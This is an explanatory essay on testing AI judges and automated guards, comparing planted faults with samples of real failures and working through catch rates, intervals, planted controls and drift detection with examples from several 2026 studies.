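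Human reviewers in the same study also agreed much more about planted faults than about real ones. Before using its 150 problem templates, the team mixed in 20 with a planted error, such as a constant ten times too large, and had three experts review each template. The experts rejected the planted errors in all 60 reviews. Twenty-two of the genuine templates were rejected by at least one expert, but those 22 received only 43 of 66 possible rejections. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, so 43 of 66 is not the rate at which the experts caught real faults.

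### Side effects of construction

Constructed failures can also be harder to catch than real ones. In 75 of the faulty runs in Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the customer received the wrong amount but the reply stated the right one, because the program that planted the fault kept the original reply. A real agent at the same desk stated the amount it had actually paid in all 20 of its refund replies.

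Because the reply was unchanged, the reply-only judge had no way to see the fault. A real agent's reply would at least have given a different number, so the construction made this judge look worse. It made the judge that read every step look better, because the reply now contradicted the payment, which made the fault easier to catch.

The clean runs used for comparison can be unrealistic too. After seeing the results, Mohammadi wrote a rule that checks whether the agent used its tools in the required order. It caught all 50 faults of one type and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by the real agent that had passed all the other rules. Some of these may have been genuine breaches of procedure, since no other rule required that order. The clean runs could not have revealed how often the rule would flag real runs, because they all came from one fixed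 script.

### Fifteen incidents nobody had prepared for

More realistic cases don't help with a fault that nobody has imagined. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes one in a personal assistant that summarises its owner's notes every night. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages where the next step expected data. A language model then turned the messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the owner in the routine digest. Probably nobody would have written a regression guard for this in advance.

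The team's review of its first 15 incidents found none that the existing audit could have fully prevented. A result near zero was almost guaranteed, because a fault became an incident only if it got past the existing checks. The list leaves out any faults that the audit stopped, so the review can't show what share of new faults the audit would catch.

Twelve of the 15 faults lay in areas that no check covered, so adding cases to the existing areas could have helped with three at most. The system had more than 4,000 automatic tests, but people reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures.

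Later events give some support to the team's own estimate that its new guards are at least half effective against a repeat of 13 of the 15 faults. The team turned some of its lessons into automatic checks of the whole codebase, and none of those faults had recurred by the end of the study, though it covered only eight weeks. Narrow fixes did worse. Two days after the team repaired a missing import in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others.

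Deliberately looking for gaps helped somewhat. The team ran 16 scenarios designed to break the system, of which ten replayed known incidents and six probed suspected blind spots. The system passed all 16 only after the team added guards in response to the six new scenarios. People found these gaps by thinking about what might go wrong, before an incident exposed them. But somebody already suspected these gaps, so the exercise gives no estimate of how many remain.

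### What an easy case can prove

Defenders of constructed failures can reply that an easy case is still worth running, because a judge that fails it has a serious problem. For example, 67 of the assistant's own checks had been running empty code for months because of a mismatch in a configuration file, and they passed every time. The team discovered this only when it broke something on purpose and a new check did not catch it. The planted fault did not have to resemble a real one to reveal that the checks did not work.

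For a judge that works, but badly, the argument depends on two conditions. The constructed cases must be easier than real faults of the same type, so that the judge's catch rate on them is an upper limit on its catch rate on the real ones. The fault must also be one that the system might produce. The shop's 90-day refund guard probably meets both conditions, since a real answer could easily promise the wrong period but would seldom be so far off. A judge that misses it will probably miss subtler errors in the refund period too.

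The misstated rules in *EngTrace* fail the first condition. In one planted step, the solution gives the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, when it should be area divided by perimeter. The calculation in that step still divides the area by the perimeter, 6.48 by 7.5, and gets the correct result of 0.864. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 flagged the step and MiMo did not. A model that had actually inverted the formula would probably have divided 7.5 by 6.48 and got 1.157, which is much easier to catch, so MiMo might still detect the natural version of this mistake. The second condition is doubtful too, since at most three of the 178 natural errors in solutions with correct answers were conceptual.

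Passing an easy case proves much less than failing one. Suppose the shop's judge could be in one of three states, and the team runs 30 independent guards with gross faults:

| State of the judge | Gross faults caught | Real faults caught | Chance of catching all 30 guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak | 98% | 30% | 55% |
| Good | 99% | 80% | 74% |

If the judge catches all 30 gross faults, the team can rule out a broken judge. But a good judge is only about 1.4 times as likely as a weak one to get this result. If the team thought the two equally likely beforehand, the chance that the judge is good is now about 58%. Catching another 30 gross faults would raise that to only 65%. Ten real failures would usually be enough to tell a judge that catches 80% of them from one that catches 30%.

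## Dividing effort between constructed and real failures

A team learns more about a working judge from ten real failures than from 60 easy guards. But rare failures take a lot of work to find, and guards are available before the system has failed. Most teams therefore need both.

| | Constructed failures | Sample of real outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | As soon as somebody can describe a fault | Once the system has failed often enough |
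| Cost per failure | Writing one case and checking its label | About 100 labels at 1% prevalence, 1,000 at 0.1% |
| What it estimates | The catch rate on listed faults, as constructed | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate on current outputs |
| What it cannot see | Unlisted faults, and how common each fault is | Faults that the system doesn't have yet, or that are too rare for the sample |
| How it misleads | Easy cases make a weak judge look good | A rate based on a few failures looks more precise than it is |
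| Use after an update | The team can rerun the same cases | The team needs labels for the new version's outputs |

Constructed cases can be quick to write. MPT Solutions reports writing 60 student answers for its grader in one session. If 1% of real outputs are failures, finding 60 failures would mean labeling about 6,000 outputs.

### A budget of 600 labels

Suppose the shop's reviewers can label 600 answers before the next release, and 1% of the assistant's answers are faulty. If they label 600 random answers, they will find about six faults, with a 6% chance of finding two or fewer. If the judge catches five of six, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 36% to nearly 100%. (The exact method gives wider intervals than the Wilson method used earlier, and is safer with so few cases.)

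Alternatively, they can check 100 constructed failures and 100 clean twins, and label 400 random answers. If the judge catches 90 of the constructed failures, the interval for its catch rate is 82% to 95%. If it flags two of the twins, the interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.2% to 7%. These figures are much more precise, but the catch rate applies only to the listed faults as the team built them. The 400 random answers will contain about four faults, which is too few to measure sensitivity, but one may be a kind nobody listed.

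How much the team gives up by moving 200 labels to guards and twins depends on the prevalence. The intervals below assume that the judge catches about 80% of the faults:

| Prevalence | Faults in 600 random answers | Interval for sensitivity | Faults in 400 random answers | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 68–89% | 40 | 64–91% |
| 5% | 30 | 61–92% | 20 | 56–94% |
| 1% | 6 | 36–100% | 4 | 19–99% |
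| 0.1% | Usually 0 or 1 | No useful estimate | Usually 0 | No useful estimate |

At a 10% failure rate, random answers alone give a fair estimate of the judge's sensitivity to faults the assistant already has. Guards for those faults would add little, so the team needs guards mainly for faults that an update might introduce. At 1%, neither sample gives a useful estimate of sensitivity, so the team loses little by moving the 200 labels. At 0.1%, the team will learn about the judge's misses almost entirely from constructed failures, unless it can find a group of suspicious answers to sample more heavily.

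The cost of a miss matters too. The 200 extra random answers also improve the chance of meeting a fault that nobody listed:

| How often the unlisted fault occurs | Chance of meeting it in 400 answers | Chance in 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 6% |

The extra answers help most with faults that occur about once in 500 answers, because reviewers will probably see much more common faults without the extra answers and miss much rarer ones even with them.

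Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that an unlisted fault affects one answer in 1,000. The extra 200 random answers raise the chance of finding such a fault by 12 percentage points, so there is about a 6% chance that they reveal a fault the team would otherwise miss. Suppose the team also sees a 2% chance that the next update introduces a listed fault that the judge misses. The guards would almost certainly reveal that gap. If both faults would cost the shop the same, the random answers are worth three times as much as the guards. If the listed fault would cost more than three times as much as the unlisted one, for example because the assistant tells customers that a recalled battery is safe, the guards are worth more.

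If the unlisted fault affected one answer in 100, the extra answers would have less than a 1% chance of changing the outcome, and the guards would be the better choice even if both options took the same effort. All these probabilities are guesses, but writing them down at least lets the team see which guess its decision depends on.

The balance also changes over time, because the team can reuse guards but must label new answers for each version of the assistant. After preparing 100 pairs before one release, it can use most of the next 600 labels for real answers and the rest for a few new guards.

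### Correcting an observed rate with planted controls

A team can also mix constructed cases with real ones and use the judge's errors on the constructed cases to correct the judge's results on the real ones. Farrag (2026) did this in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, a study of a Google tool. With this tool, a developer and an AI agent (the "elephant") work out a software design in a long conversation. Fresh agents (the "goldfish") then review the design document without seeing the conversation.

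Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. In each document, three defects were omissions of agreed decisions, three were conflicts with requirements stated only in the conversation, and three were visible in the document itself. AI reviewers wrote reports on the documents, and a panel of three models, the counterpart of the shop's judge, judged which defects each report had identified.

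To test the panel, Farrag added two kinds of control:

1. Positive controls were artificial review comments that described a planted defect correctly. The panel should have recognised all of them, and recognised 3,362 of 3,384, or 99.3%.
2. Sham defects were descriptions of problems that the document didn't have. The panel should not have credited any report with finding one, and did so in 26 of 2,256 cases, or 1.2%.

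The panel didn't know which items were controls. Farrag used the two rates as sensitivity and false-alarm rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula, calculating them separately for each type of review and defect. The table gives the differences in detection rate between reviewers, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Observed | Corrected | Interval for the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing decisions: reviewer with the conversation minus reviewer without it | +32.4 | +32.6 | 23.6 to 41.4 |
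| Visible defects: reviewer without the conversation minus reviewer with it | +0.9 | +0.6 | −3.3 to 4.7 |
| All defects: Google's five-stage review minus a single reviewer, both without the conversation | −5.4 | −7.8 | −12.5 to −3.3 |

The correction hardly changed the large difference, but it increased the difference between the five-stage review and the single reviewer by almost half. This is probably because the panel credited the five-stage reports with 11 of 282 sham defects, a much higher rate than for the other reports. Some of these may not be the panel's errors, because a reviewer can allege a nonexistent defect that happens to match a sham one.

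The controls also exposed a problem with the panel's instructions. Under the original wording, the rate for sham defects exceeded the study's 5% limit on the first 12 documents, so Farrag clarified how closely a comment had to match a defect and finalized the new wording before judging the other 35. The five-stage review's disadvantage was only 3.9 points under the old wording, with an interval that included zero, so this result is less secure than the one for missing decisions.

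The correction assumes that the panel errs as often on real review comments as on the controls. Farrag states this assumption but had no independent human labels to test it. A model wrote the positive controls to describe the defects, whereas a reviewer's own comment may only hint at a defect.

According to the panel, the reviewer without the conversation found 62.4% of the missing decisions. If the panel recognised only 85% of that reviewer's genuine findings, the true figure would be about 73%, and the advantage of having the conversation would shrink from 33 points to about 22. That advantage would still be large, but an error of this size could erase an eight-point difference.

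Farrag also tested the reviewers on 11 documents that each had a real defect the developers later corrected. The single reviewer without the conversation found four of the 11 (36%), compared with 88% of the visible planted defects. The comparison is rough, because some of the real defects may have been impossible to spot from the document alone.

The shop could use the same design to estimate its fault rate. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 answers, catches 90% of the guards, and flags 2% of the sound answers in the random sample. The corrected fault rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%. But if the judge catches only half of the real faults, the rate is 2.1%. The 400 random labels would contain about four faults at the lower rate and eight at the higher, so they would give only weak evidence of which rate is right.

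### Planting faults in real traffic

Constructed failures can also show how large a regression has to be before a team would notice it in ordinary traffic. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) tested the release gate of their own business-analysis agent on records of 8,537 exchanges with 1,136 users.

They first checked for false alarms by splitting the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and comparing the halves. Since the halves differed only by chance, every alarm was false. A test that treated each exchange as independent raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. A test that accounted for heavy users and used recalibrated thresholds raised at least one in 4.5% of the splits.

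Ren and Ahn then rewrote some of the exchanges in one half, for example by blanking the agent's answer. Failures originally affected 3.6% of exchanges, and that rate had to rise by 3.2 points, nearly doubling, for the gate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The gate was much less sensitive to users having to repeat a request, where the rise had to reach 18.1 points.

Fixed rules easily detected most of the planted faults, so these limits come mainly from the amount of traffic. A team with similar traffic that relied only on real failures could ship a serious regression and see nothing unusual in its figures.

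### When to rerun the guards

A team should rerun its guards and their clean twins whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or rubric, or the software that prepares the judge's input. It should also rerun them on a schedule, to catch changes the provider doesn't announce. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports that a vendor's upgrade to one of MagicSchool's judge models cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. MagicSchool's team had to spend time confirming that the answers had not got worse. Stored clean twins would probably have settled this quickly, because the upgraded judge would have started flagging them too.

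*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops a continuous version of this check. While the current judge scores new traffic, it also keeps rescoring "anchors", a fixed set of real outputs that humans have already scored. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it did so in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. So a small set of guards can reveal a broken judge but will often miss a slight change in strictness.

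Frequent checking requires a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks. Li found that repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

As with labelled answers, the team has to keep some guards out of judge tuning. MagicSchool tested new judge settings on 570 severe constructed failures, and accepted settings for its most critical judges only if they caught every relevant case. All 21 judges then caught 100% of their cases, but the critical judges' settings had been chosen for doing so, so the same cases can't independently measure how well those judges work. The shop could tune its judge on 70 of the 100 guards and reserve 30 for the final check, keeping all versions of the same answer in the same group. If someone edits the prompt because the judge missed a reserved guard, that guard becomes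 a tuning case and the team needs a new one.

### Turning real failures into guards

Every confirmed natural failure should become a guard, paired with a clean version of the same case. A complaint can also suggest a group of cases. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) derives checks for AI-written clinical notes from complaints and tests them by planting the corresponding defects. A judge given only the broad criterion that content was in the wrong section located the defect in all 126 altered notes, but it was useless because it also flagged clean ones. Asking one specific question at a time, while keeping the rules and examples the same, raised the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate by 0.19 to 0.26 across three models.

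Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Don't Trust*, describe how this works in practice at Meta. Their system, EvoPilot, uses AI agents to run experiments on video search. Its checks decide whether a comparison between two versions is valid. Four observed failures led to new checks:

| What went wrong | New check |
|---|---|
| Two versions returned different numbers of videos, despite having the same setting | Compare the numbers they really returned |
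| The evaluation software changed the meaning of its metric | Require the same version of the software for both results |
| The test data came from the period used for training | Require the test period to follow the training period |
| An intended code change had disappeared | Confirm that the code differs and the new setting took effect |

Both versions of the search were set to return 600 videos, but one returned 3,000. Because of this mismatch, a scoring component appeared to lower the hit rate (the share of videos chosen by users that the search returned) by 22 points in an earlier experiment. In a later comparison where both versions returned the same number of videos, the component raised the hit rate by 3.2 points.

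Fu and colleagues tested ten checks, each on one valid record and a copy of it containing one fault. The checks accepted all ten valid records and blocked all ten faulty ones. If the faulty records are treated as ten independent trials, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, and each check was tested on only one faulty record. Fu and colleagues say that the test doesn't establish how many faults the checks would catch in use or how often they would block valid work.

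They also don't credit any check with preventing the incident that led to it. The checks on the number of videos and the evaluation software were added after the study, so the only evidence for them comes from replayed records. Their catalogue contains 38 incidents, but a written lesson is only advice to the agents until somebody turns it into a check that can stop an experiment.

### A guard that never reached its condition

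*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives a stricter test of what such guards can do, involving the personal assistant that once reported a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". Wu built an observer with five fixed rules based on past incidents. When a rule fires, a language model reads the text and must quote evidence from it.

The rules caught all six known failures in the test set and flagged none of the four clean outputs. When Wu switched off the rule that caught each known failure, that failure got through, so the test result depended on those rules. But the rules caught none of four new kinds of failure, such as an invented conference acceptance. In normal operation the language model reads only what a rule has flagged, so it would not have read these four.

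In 12 days of live use, the observer flagged nothing, so its precision for that period is zero divided by zero. Wu had committed beforehand to reporting this as undefined, which avoided any temptation to call it 100%.

A guard can also pass because its test data never creates the condition it is meant to test. The assistant's nightly summary was taking almost all its citations from a single month, because the software always read one end of a growing archive. The first repair only moved the problem to the archive's other end, yet all 22 of its tests passed, because they checked the mechanism and not which months the user would see. The test archive was also small enough to fit within the size limit, so the software returned all of it, and the guard passed twice without testing how the software chose what to leave out.

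Wu later found a similar fault in an alert for a complete outage of the language model. The alert searched for a message that the monitored program never wrote. Its test passed because the test itself supplied the message.

The shop's team could make the same mistake when testing whether its judge can handle a long refund policy. If the software cuts documents at 8,000 words, a guard with a 500-word policy will never reach the limit. The guard needs a policy longer than 8,000 words, with the relevant clause past that point. The team should also turn off the protection and confirm that the guard fails.

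### Retiring guards

A growing set of scenarios needs pruning. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) warns that some scenarios may no longer cover what a system does, and that others may fit known good responses so closely that they hide real regressions. In its tests, one category stayed at 100% during stable periods, and the remedy was to add harder follow-up questions.

The shop's team can find out which guards still distinguish a good judge from a worse one by running the current judge and deliberately weakened versions on the set. One version might lack the refund policy, and another might use a smaller model. A guard that every version catches is useful for little except detecting a judge that has stopped working. A dozen of these are enough, and harder cases can replace the rest. A guard that every version misses may point to a real gap, so the team should check its label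 before removing it. When the refund policy changes, the team must update or delete every guard whose label depends on the old policy.

Removing easy guards lowers the catch rate even if the judge hasn't changed, so the team should run both the old and new judges on the revised set before comparing them.

### What the team may claim

After all this, the shop's team could write:

> We ran judge version 14, with its production prompt and inputs, on 100 independent constructed failures of the five listed types and on their 100 clean twins. It flagged 90 of the failures (95% interval 82–95%) and 2 of the clean twins (95% interval 0.2–7%). We had used none of these cases to tune the judge.

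The team can't conclude from the sentence that the judge catches 90% of real faults, or that it catches each of the five types equally well. The sentence also doesn't cover unlisted faults, the share of the assistant's answers that are faulty, or a judge whose model or prompt has since changed. The team can't claim that the gate would have blocked a release unless the cases went through the whole production path.

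These limits apply even to a perfect score. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes its capture rate as "not a population recall estimate". A perfect score gives a lower bound of only 73.5% for the judge with the fewest severe cases (12), compared with 95.4% for the judge with the most (79).

The shop's team should report the result from real answers next to the result from the guards. For the real answers, the team could write, "Reviewers found four faults in 400 random answers from the current version, and the judge had flagged three of them."
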